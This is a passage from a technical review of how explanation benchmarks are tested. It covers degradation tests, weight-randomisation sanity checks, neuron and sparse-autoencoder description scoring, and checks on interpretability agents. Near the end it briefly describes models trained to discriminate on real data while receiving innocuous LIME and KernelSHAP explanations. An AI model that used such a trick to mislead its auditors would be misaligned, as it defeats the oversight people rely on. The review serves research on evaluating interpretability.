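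The direction of the effect depends on the reference, however. In the six-feature example, mixing in a shuffled copy lowered sparseness from 0.50 to 0.27, because the noise filled in the zeros. Noise would probably also lower the sparseness of a heatmap with a large empty background, so sparseness could pass a degradation test there without measuring faithfulness any better.

Shuffling doesn't enlarge a curve's values, so the low shares for shuffled curves may instead come from correlated features. If two features always rise and fall together and have the same curve, every example gets two equal attributions, such as (2, 2) or (−1, −1). Shuffling each curve separately produces pairs like (2, −1), which are more concentrated.

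Reversing the direction of both scores would not make them useful measures of faithfulness. Reversed sparseness would be right in about 63% of comparisons at the lowest noise level, compared with 94% for faithfulness correlation.

### Why a stability score can pass

Max-sensitivity did almost as well as the best measures, although it never compares an explanation with the model's output. It records how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly, here by 0.1 standard deviations. It therefore detects jagged curves, which both noise and shuffling produce.

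A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a normally distributed feature has a straight curve stored at 20 points, and both the feature and the curve have a standard deviation of 1. Moving the input by 0.1 then changes the intact attribution by 0.1. Near the middle, neighbouring points are about 0.125 apart. With noise at 0.5, their values typically differ by about 0.7, so the same move changes the attribution by nearly 0.6. Even the mildest damage is easy to detect, which may be why max-sensitivity's results hardly vary between damage levels.

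Max-sensitivity would not detect smooth damage. Turning every curve upside down gives every attribution the wrong sign but leaves the score unchanged, and flattening every curve to zero gives a perfect score. Max-sensitivity will also penalise a correct explanation of a model with an abrupt threshold, because that explanation has to change abruptly.

Selbæk and Hammer also used the measures to rank PDP, ALE, SHAP and LIME on the same model. Rankings by max-sensitivity had an average correlation of only 0.035 with rankings by rebuilt predictions, compared with 0.452 for faithfulness correlation and 0.433 for infidelity. Max-sensitivity passed the degradation test but is a poor guide to which real explanation best reproduces the model. Infidelity failed on shuffled curves, although its rankings agreed moderately well with those by rebuilt predictions.

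Stability may still be worth measuring alongside faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced max-sensitivity, found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually lowered both its sensitivity and its infidelity when the smoothing was moderate. An unstable explanation may contain noise that smoothing can remove.

Selbæk and Hammer warn that their test may suit some measures better than others, because they damaged the curves and several of the measures use attributions computed from those curves. Damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might produce a different ranking. They consider the failures more conclusive, arguing that a measure that ranks a shuffled explanation above an intact one is not measuring faithfulness. That conclusion holds for infidelity as they applied it, but not necessarily for infidelity applied to slopes. The experiment comes from a single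 preprint and covers only tabular data, so its ranking of the measures may not carry over to image heatmaps.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Stability scores are high for explanations that stay the same when the input hardly changes, whereas a model-randomisation check requires the explanation to change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and explained the same image again. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

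"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" scrambled a network's layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and in a separate experiment one at a time. It compared heatmaps by rank correlation and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed.

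For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. A similar method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, shows why. Suppose the inputs are (10, 8, 1, 0) and scrambling changes the gradients from (2, −1, 3, 1) to (1, 2, −2, 3). The attributions change from (20, −8, 3, 0) to (10, 16, −2, 0). The rank correlation between them is −0.4 with signs, but 0.8 for absolute values, because the two largest inputs have the largest absolute attributions both times.

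Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient. Many researchers go further and rank methods by how much their heatmaps change when the model's weights are scrambled. This makes the check a benchmark, which can be tested with worthless explanations like any other. A method that returns fresh random numbers every time will score extremely well, because its heatmaps change completely on each run.

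### Why noise improves the result

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this problem is built into the similarity measures. For a patch of the original heatmap A and the same patch of the new heatmap B,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Their theorem fixes the means and assumes that the expected covariance isn't negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for uncorrelated noise. The minimum is at most

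C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second fraction, so if it can't be negative, that fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero. The other fraction, which contains the means, can't exceed 1. If the covariance can be negative, a covariance of zero may not give the exact minimum, but noise still scores close to zero.

Suppose a method's heatmaps before and after scrambling have equal means, variances of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.6, and let C₂ be 0.0009. The table shows their SSIM after adding different amounts of independent noise to both heatmaps. A low SSIM counts as good.

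| Noise, in standard deviations of the heatmap | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| Noise only | 0.01 |

The score improves with each step of degradation. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error, so replacing SSIM with either doesn't solve the problem. Gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which could explain why gradient methods do so well in these checks.

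Binder and colleagues first showed that two kinds of evaluation conflict. On ImageNet photographs, they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's output. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network layer by layer, clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation check reversed this ranking. The conflict doesn't establish which ranking is right. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal scores have faults too, and several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP. But the theorem doesn't depend on this experiment.

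### What scrambling leaves in place

An explanation can also legitimately stay similar after scrambling only the upper layers, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful explanation will assign the lake no importance before or after scrambling.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equally many strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. If the strong signals together raise the neuron's output, the chance that the weak ones raise it at least as much is no more than about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained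 clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

They recommend using the check only to establish whether scrambling affects the explanation. Methods that pass should not be ranked by how much their explanations change.

### Two revised checks

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the sanity check by scrambling layers from the input upwards. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first scrambled layer whether scrambling started at the input or the output, but the heatmaps changed more when it started at the input. Guided backpropagation heatmaps, which had seemed nearly insensitive to the weights, changed much more in this order.

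The smooth check is meant to remove noise from the explanations before comparing them. It adds noise to the input 50 times, averages the 50 explanations for the original network and the 50 for the scrambled one, and compares the two averages. SSIM rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly at all for guided backpropagation, as expected if noise had been improving the gradient methods' scores. But the largest difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains only a small part of the differences or the averaging left much of the noise in place. The procedure also treats methods equally only if all of them start out noisy. SmoothGrad already averages over noisy inputs, so the extra step changes the comparison between it and the plain gradient.

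Their efficient check avoids comparing heatmaps altogether. It sorts the attributions of each heatmap into 100 bins by value, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights are scrambled:

score = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

A scrambled network's explanation should be less orderly. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. Random attributions have about the same entropy before and after scrambling and score close to 0, so noise no longer gets a top score. In the experiments, random attributions did worse under this check than under the original one, although they still ranked slightly above LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad in some settings. The ranking of real methods also changed considerably, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

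A histogram, however, does not record where the values are. Moving every attribution to a wrong pixel would leave both entropies, and therefore the score, unchanged. Like sparseness and complexity, the efficient check would not respond to a degradation series made by shuffling.

Hedström and colleagues also ran MetaQuantus, the procedure that tests whether scores remain stable under minor changes and react to disruptive ones. Across 16 combinations of datasets, networks and explanation methods, the efficient check had the best result in nine and the smooth check in seven. Their average scores were 0.65 and 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the original check. These improvements are modest on a scale where a dummy with constant scores gets 0.5, and many of the differences are within the variation between runs.

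### How recent studies use the check

Researchers know about these problems but often address only some of them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticized it, but reports rank correlation, which has the same weakness. It also assigns a similarity of 0 to blank heatmaps, so a method that returns a blank heatmap for a scrambled network appears perfectly sensitive. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions the shortcomings but still treats lower similarity as evidence that its own methods depend more strongly on the weights.

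Whether explanations appear to change when a model is scrambled can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares 28 explanations per method before and after fully scrambling an image model. For the model's built-in explanations, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two heatmaps whose values are all positive and vary little. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, two unrelated heatmaps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method under all four of its measures, but by top-tenth overlap, at 0.225, it was the second least sensitive of the six methods.

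*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models for weather and other Earth systems, scrambles all the weights at once with five random seeds. It compares the trained model's explanations with those of the scrambled models and, as a useful baseline, compares the scrambled models' explanations with one another. High similarity among the scrambled models' explanations would reveal structure that comes from the input or the architecture rather than from training.

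To get a separate baseline for noise, a tester can compare the unchanged model's heatmaps for an input and a slightly altered copy of it. If these differ as much as the heatmaps from before and after the weights are scrambled, the scrambling check provides no evidence that the explanation depends on the weights.

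## Testing benchmarks for explanations written in words

Testers degrade a description like "this neuron responds to pets" by damaging something connected to the text, such as the set of examples a label covers, the claims in a longer description, or the evidence behind it. The text has no values to shuffle or mix with noise, and changing its words at random would mostly produce nonsense, which almost any benchmark could detect.

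### Turning a label into numbers

Researchers often describe single units of a network in words. A unit can be a neuron or any other part whose activation is a single number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted scoring methods from 19 studies into a common framework. It uses two lists of numbers for the same inputs:

- a, the unit's activation on each input
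- c, whether the concept in the description is present in each input (1 or 0, or a value in between)

The score is a function of a and c. Studies differ in which function they use and in the source of c, which can be dataset labels, human raters, another AI model, or images generated to show the concept. The description affects the score only through c, so a tester can damage c without changing the description's wording.

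Suppose six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the first three. The label "pet" is exactly right, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. Recall, the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron is active, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above all the other labels.

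Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests:

1. In the missing-labels test, they change each 1 in c to 0 with probability ½, which makes the concept about half as broad.
2. In the extra-labels test, they change each 0 in c to 1 with probability m/(n − m), where m is the number of 1s and n the number of inputs. This makes the concept about twice as broad.

The score should fall in both tests. Every measure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 on average for more than 90% of neurons in each test. It has to do so for both real units and simulated neurons that match their concept exactly.

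### A neuron that matches its concept exactly

The table compares four concepts as explanations of a neuron that has an activation of 1 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. The first concept covers exactly the 100 active inputs, the second covers half of them, the third covers all of them plus 100 inactive inputs, and the fourth is unrelated and covers only 100 inactive inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the concept and the neuron agree, and balanced accuracy is the average of that share on active and on inactive inputs. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

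| Measure | Exact | Half as broad | Twice as broad | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 | −0.01 |

The label that is twice as broad still has a recall of 1, but its precision falls to 0.5. Balanced accuracy falls by only 0.005 because the label is wrong on just 100 of the 9,900 inactive inputs. Accuracy is high for every label, even the unrelated one. A label that never applied to any input would have an accuracy of 0.99, the same as the broad label, even though the broad label covers every input that activates the neuron.

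The problem gets worse when the neuron is rarely active. If it responds to 100 of 1,000,000 inputs, the broad label has an accuracy of 0.9999 and a balanced accuracy of 0.99995, while its IoU is still 0.5. Both kinds of accuracy pass the two tests when the simulated neuron is active on one in 10 inputs, but not when it is active on one in 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from measures that handle rare concepts badly.

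### Which measures pass

They tested 18 measures on real units from eight settings, including image and language models. Besides the measures above, they used AUC, the probability that an active input gets a higher value of c than an inactive one (with ties counted as half), and AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The "inverse" measures swap the roles of neuron and concept. WPMI rewards concepts that are present when the neuron is active and penalises common ones. "Top-and-random" means half of the scored inputs come from those with the highest activations.

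| Measure | Score fell: missing labels | Score fell: extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
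| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |

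Inverse AUPRC did well on real units but failed on simulated neurons active on half of the inputs. WPMI passed or failed depending on its settings. Precision's 45.7% is close to the 50% expected by chance, because deleting random examples of a concept leaves precision unchanged on average.

Recall's failure matters most in practice because a common way to check a neuron's description measures only recall. People look at the inputs that activate the neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. A description that is too broad, such as "animal" or even "thing", would therefore do as well as "pet". This check is popular because nobody has to label the other inputs.

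Image generators cause the opposite problem. If a researcher generates pictures of dogs and labels all other pictures as having no dogs, some of those will contain dogs, so c has missing labels from the start. Studies that use generated images tend to choose measures that tolerate missing labels, such as the mean activation difference, but these also tolerate descriptions that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall with human raters and precision with generated images, then combining the two into F1.

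### How far the pass rule can be trusted

Some of the failures depend on the 0.001 threshold. For the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 in only 23% of extra-labels tests, but by more than 0.0001 in 99.8%. With the lower threshold, balanced accuracy would have passed both tests on these neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that it would still fail on neurons that activate rarely enough, because the drop approaches zero as neurons activate less often, whereas F1 loses a third of its value at any frequency.

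That argument is good for balanced accuracy, whose drop of 0.005 in the example is 1% of the distance between its scores for the exact and unrelated labels. It is weaker for accuracy, whose drop of 0.01 is half of the distance between its own two scores. Under a fixed threshold, a measure with a narrow range counts as unresponsive even when it ranks the labels correctly.

Adding random examples to a concept is also a simplification, since a description that is too broad usually covers a family of related things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tried replacing ImageNet classes with their smallest superclass in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The measures that had passed with random additions also passed this test. Balanced accuracy improved from 0% to 65% and AUC from 17% to 52%, perhaps because many real superclasses are more than twice as broad as the class they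 replace.

A separate experiment tested whether each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones, using units whose function is known, mostly final-layer neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as F1, although it had failed the missing-labels test. Most of the wrong labels were probably for unrelated concepts, which precision detects easily.

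Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a measure is reliable. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of some units in a bird classifier, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, according to their table. The results for the other measures didn't change. The researchers recommend correlation, which is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the averages.

### Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features

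A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The features start out unlabeled, so a person or an AI model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes a description. Another model then tries to predict the feature's activations from the description. These features are meant to be rarely active, and many measures fail on rarely active features.

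To save money, researchers often score descriptions on top-and-random samples. Anthropic researchers did this for features in 2023 and 2024, using rank correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated such samples with 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones. If a unit is active on 1% of inputs and its label is twice as broad, each random input has a 1% chance of being one of the wrongly included ones. The probability that the sample contains any of them is

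1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

In the other 78% of samples, the broad label is indistinguishable from the exact one. This agrees with the simulation, in which the correlation fell in 22.6% of cases. Weighting the sampled inputs to correct for the oversampling would remove the bias, but a sample this small would still usually miss the errors.

Another useful control is to score features from an untrained model. A tester replaces the model's weights with random ones, trains a new sparse autoencoder on its activations, and writes and scores descriptions as before. If these descriptions score as well as those for the trained model, high scores are not evidence that the features reflect what the model learned.

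However, such a result would not show that the score is faulty. Even with random weights, a language model turns each word into a characteristic pattern of activations, so a feature might respond only to the word "bank". The description "the word 'bank'" would then be correct and should receive full marks. A tester can check the score itself by pairing each feature with another feature's description, which should lower the score to about the level of the unrelated label in the table.

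### Removing claims from a description

Longer descriptions contain several claims, which a tester can remove one at a time. Šekrst and Geld discuss such a test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a few lines of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The description scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

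Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method, deleted single claims and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they deleted true claims than when they deleted false ones. Among false claims, it rose more for those related to the input text than for unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstruction a weak check on individual claims.

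Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well by identifying the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They give the example of a state described as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of that description may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second part with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

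The deletion test can't settle this, because every deleted claim was about the input text and none was about the model's reasoning. An intervention can test claims about what a model's internal state does. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as one would expect if the features represented those states.

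### Adding noise to an agent's evidence

AI agents can now run such experiments and write up the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, groups of model components that together perform a task. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers had already sorted 18 attention heads (components that move information between words) into six roles for this task. Heads in one role, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

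The agent investigates each head and describes its role. Another model, GPT-5, then matches the description to one of the experts' descriptions. Accuracy is the share of heads matched to the right role. Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler system that writes its description in one step from a fixed set of results.

High accuracy on this task might come from memory rather than from the experiments. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their roles. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms.

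To find out whether the answers depended on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled copy before the systems received them:

result = (1 − α) × original + α × permuted

Shuffling a head's attention weights, for example, assigns them to the wrong words. The researchers tested α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds for each value. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially for both systems.

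The fall in performance rules out a system that answers purely from memory, because such a system would do equally well at α = 1, where the results contain no usable pattern. Haklay and colleagues say the flat part could reflect memory or an ability to find the original pattern despite the noise.

The second reading is plausible because the noise in these experiments hides less than it seems to. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name in every prompt. At α = 0.6, the name keeps at least 0.36, and the permutation usually gives some other word about 0.54. A single prompt would mislead the agent. But if the permutation changes each time, the larger value goes to a different word in each of ten prompts while the right name keeps its 0.36, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

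The fall at high α is also consistent with partial memory, where an agent remembers the six roles and uses the evidence only to choose between them. In another task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but still guessed a broadly similar mechanism. A tester could separate memory from evidence by secretly returning the results for one head when the agent asks about another. The agent should then describe the head that produced the results if it relies on evidence, or the head it asked about if it relies on memory.

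The experts' descriptions are not a perfect reference either. One head in another model, Pythia-160M, was described in published work as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately than the published description could lose marks.

One proposed score needs no expert descriptions. It is calculated by swapping the weights of two attention heads and measuring how much the model's output changes, since heads with the same role should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the heads in the GPT-2 small task scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The score can detect a bad grouping, but it would not change if every description were false and the groups stayed the same.

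### Explanations of a model's answers

Language models can also explain individual answers in a sentence or two. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of faithfulness measures for such explanations in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. The task was natural-language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premises were photographs, and a separate model based on GPT-2 wrote the explanations.

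Their own measure, faithfulness through counterfactuals (FTC), rewrites the hypothesis according to the explanation and checks whether the classifier gives the answer the explanation implies. If the classifier accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The version in the table has a maximum of 1 and no minimum.

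Sia and colleagues gave the explaining model only one of its three usual inputs to make its explanations unfaithful by construction. They compared FTC with two other faithfulness measures. LAS tests whether an explanation helps another model predict the classifier's answer, and LRA tests whether answers and explanations are similarly robust to noise in the input. BERTScore and METEOR only measure how similar an explanation is to one written by a human.

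| Input to the explaining model | FTC | LRA | LAS | BERTScore | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, premise and answer | 0.126 | 0.788 | 0.047 | 0.888 | 0.245 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.200 | 0.561 | −0.035 | 0.885 | 0.233 |
| Premise only | −0.055 | 0.298 | −0.063 | 0.869 | 0.120 |
| Answer only | −0.245 | 0.630 | 0.068 | 0.865 | 0.097 |

Explanations written from the answer alone got the best LAS score. The form of an explanation can reveal the answer, since "A is not B" suggests a contradiction whatever A and B are. LAS adjusts for such leaks, but the adjustment may not be enough when most explanations leak the answer.

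Sia and colleagues take the results as evidence that FTC is sensitive to unfaithful explanations. The test is too easy to support a much stronger conclusion. BERTScore and METEOR also rank the complete explanations first, although neither uses the classifier, so a measure can pass by giving higher scores to text that resembles what people write. A measure that ranked the four rows at random would rank the first one highest a quarter of the time. As Sia and colleagues acknowledge, giving the explaining model all its inputs doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

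Explanations can also take the form of a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Some faithfulness measures cut this reasoning short or insert errors, then record whether the answer changes. Because this damage is part of the measure, the measure itself still needs testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents FaithMATE, a framework for testing such measures.

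Zaman and Srivastava's extension of diagnosticity to written explanations requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. One way to get such pairs is to edit the model. Suppose a language model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asked whether the tower is in Italy. If it says yes because of the edit, an explanation that mentions Rome is faithful and one that mentions Paris is not. The two explanations can be identical except for the city, so a measure can't identify the unfaithful one by its clumsy wording. For the unedited model, the explanation that mentions Paris is the more faithful one. A measure that prefers true statements would therefore rank the pair correctly only for the unedited model.

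## What a passed or failed test shows

A benchmark's response curve plots its average score against how much the attributions have been degraded. The shape of the curve determines whether the benchmark can rank attribution methods, can only reject worthless explanations, or should not be used to measure quality at all.

### Four response curves

If the score gets worse at every step by more than sampling error, the benchmark can rank explanations of similar models and data, provided they differ by at least the smallest damage it detected. Selbæk and Hammer's rebuilt-predictions score followed this pattern. For all four explanation methods, it fell steadily as they added noise and dropped below zero when the spread of the noise was between one and two times that of the curves.

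The size of a method's lead can depend on how the score is calculated. Partial dependence plots led LIME by 0.163 on the main measure, but by only 0.043 on a variant that fits a coefficient to each curve, which makes up for the flatness of LIME's curves.

A score that falls only at extreme damage can be used to reject worthless explanations but not to rank good ones. Damage is extreme when the damaged explanation's correlation with the reference is low, whatever the value of λ. If the score stays level until that correlation drops below 0.3, a method that scores near the bottom is probably bad, but two methods near the top could differ a great deal in quality.

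A flat score says nothing about quality, so nobody should use it for that purpose unless a further run explains the result.

A score that improves as explanations are damaged is also unreliable, and reversing its direction doesn't reliably fix the problem. On CIFAR-100 with MoRF removal, ROAR ranked the damaged explanations mostly correctly for one reference and almost exactly backwards for another. Reversing ROAR would correct the ranking for the second reference but make the ranking for the first mostly wrong.

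The curve can also differ between kinds of damage, as it did between noise and shuffling for infidelity. The worst curve should then determine what the benchmark is used for, unless the tester finds and removes the cause.

### Three excuses for a flat score

A benchmark may fail to respond to damaged attributions because the damage was too small to change the order of the features. To check this, the tester can swap the largest attributions with values near zero and score the result. In the six-feature model, swapping the values of x₁ and x₆ gives (0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 4) and raises the mean MoRF output from 1.67 to 4.67. If the benchmark responds to such a swap, the original damage was probably too mild. If it doesn't, mild damage doesn't explain the failure.

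A score may also stay flat because the model has redundant features, which make several explanations equally good. For example, if a model computes the larger of x₁ and x₂ and both are 1, removing either leaves the output at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. Moving credit from x₁ to x₂ then doesn't lower a removal score. To check for redundancy, the tester can remove the suspected features separately and then together. If the output falls only when they are all gone, the features are interchangeable, and the tester should build a new series that moves credit out of the group. If the score stays flat on that series too, redundancy among those features doesn't explain it.

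When two columns carry the same information, a model may use only one of them, and another model with the same accuracy might use the other. An explanation that is right for one model therefore can't be assumed to be right for another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examines explanations across sets of models that perform about equally well. One of its tests checks whether, when two models agree on the most important feature, perturbing that feature shifts both predictions in the same direction.

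The third excuse is that the reference was poor to begin with. The best check is to run the same benchmark with the same kind of damage on a model with a planted signal. If the score falls there, the original reference is a likely cause of the failure, although the two models may also differ in other ways. If the score stays flat, a poor reference is not enough to explain the failure.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* offers a quicker check of the reference. Its score is the share of inputs on which perturbing the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than perturbing the bottom-ranked one. Random explanations should score about 50%. But the paper's rule perturbs both features by the same amount, which suits explanations that report slopes better than those that report contributions. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, the contributions relative to 0 are 3 and 5,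 so x₂ ranks first. Changing each input by 1 changes the output by 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so a correct list of contributions fails the check.

If testers confirm an excuse for a failed test, that test becomes inconclusive rather than a pass, and the benchmark still has to respond in the new run. Testers should also report every reference they tried, because a benchmark that orders four explanations at random has a 35% chance of getting the order right for at least one of ten references.

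### Why noise is an easy test

Random errors vary from feature to feature and partly cancel in an average, but the errors of real attribution methods tend to recur. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising the feature from a baseline of 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A method that reports the slope will make the feature look nearly irrelevant on every input near x = 1.

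Some scores are certain to respond to noise on average, however bad the explanation they start from. Take infidelity without the scaling factor β, and add independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to every attribution in e. Then

expected infidelity of the noisy explanation = infidelity of e + σ² · E[‖I‖²]

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the input. The increase doesn't depend on e. If I removes one feature of the six-feature model at random and σ is 1, infidelity rises from 0 to 1 for the exact attribution and from 8.67 to 9.67 for the reversed one. A tester who started from the reversed attribution would get a perfectly good response curve.

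Two criteria based on the same formula can both detect noise and still rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model computes 1 − e^(−5x₁) + x₂/2, with both inputs at 1. The slopes are (0.034, 0.5), and the contributions relative to 0 are (0.993, 0.5). If the perturbation I sets one of the features to 0, infidelity is 0 for the contributions and 0.46 for the slopes. If I changes one feature by a tiny amount, the slopes have almost no error and the contributions have more. Both versions of infidelity pass the noise test, so that test doesn't help in choosing between them.

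A benchmark can also share an error with the explanation it scores. LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) query the model on unusual inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by training models that discriminate on realistic data but receive innocuous explanations from both methods. A removal benchmark that creates similar unusual inputs might confirm the innocuous explanation, and its score would still fall as a tester added noise to that explanation.

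Patterned damage, such as sign errors or blurring, makes the test harder to pass. But it is stronger evidence if a benchmark correctly ranks two plausible explanations when the tester knows which is better.

Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest that a score can be much better at detecting damage than at ranking methods. Faithfulness correlation and their own score both detected nearly all the damage, but the two scores' rankings of four real methods had an average correlation of only 0.452. For comparison, moving the best of four methods to third place gives a correlation of 0.4. Either at least one of the scores often misranks the methods, or the two scores measure different things.

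### Criteria that test different claims

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, argues that faithfulness criteria disagree mainly because they test different claims. It includes a constructed example with one model, one input and three attributions.

The input has four features, all equal to 1, and the model's score is 20. Setting a single feature to 0 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, in order. When only two features remain, the score depends on the pair:

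| Features left | Model's score |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 7 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 6 |

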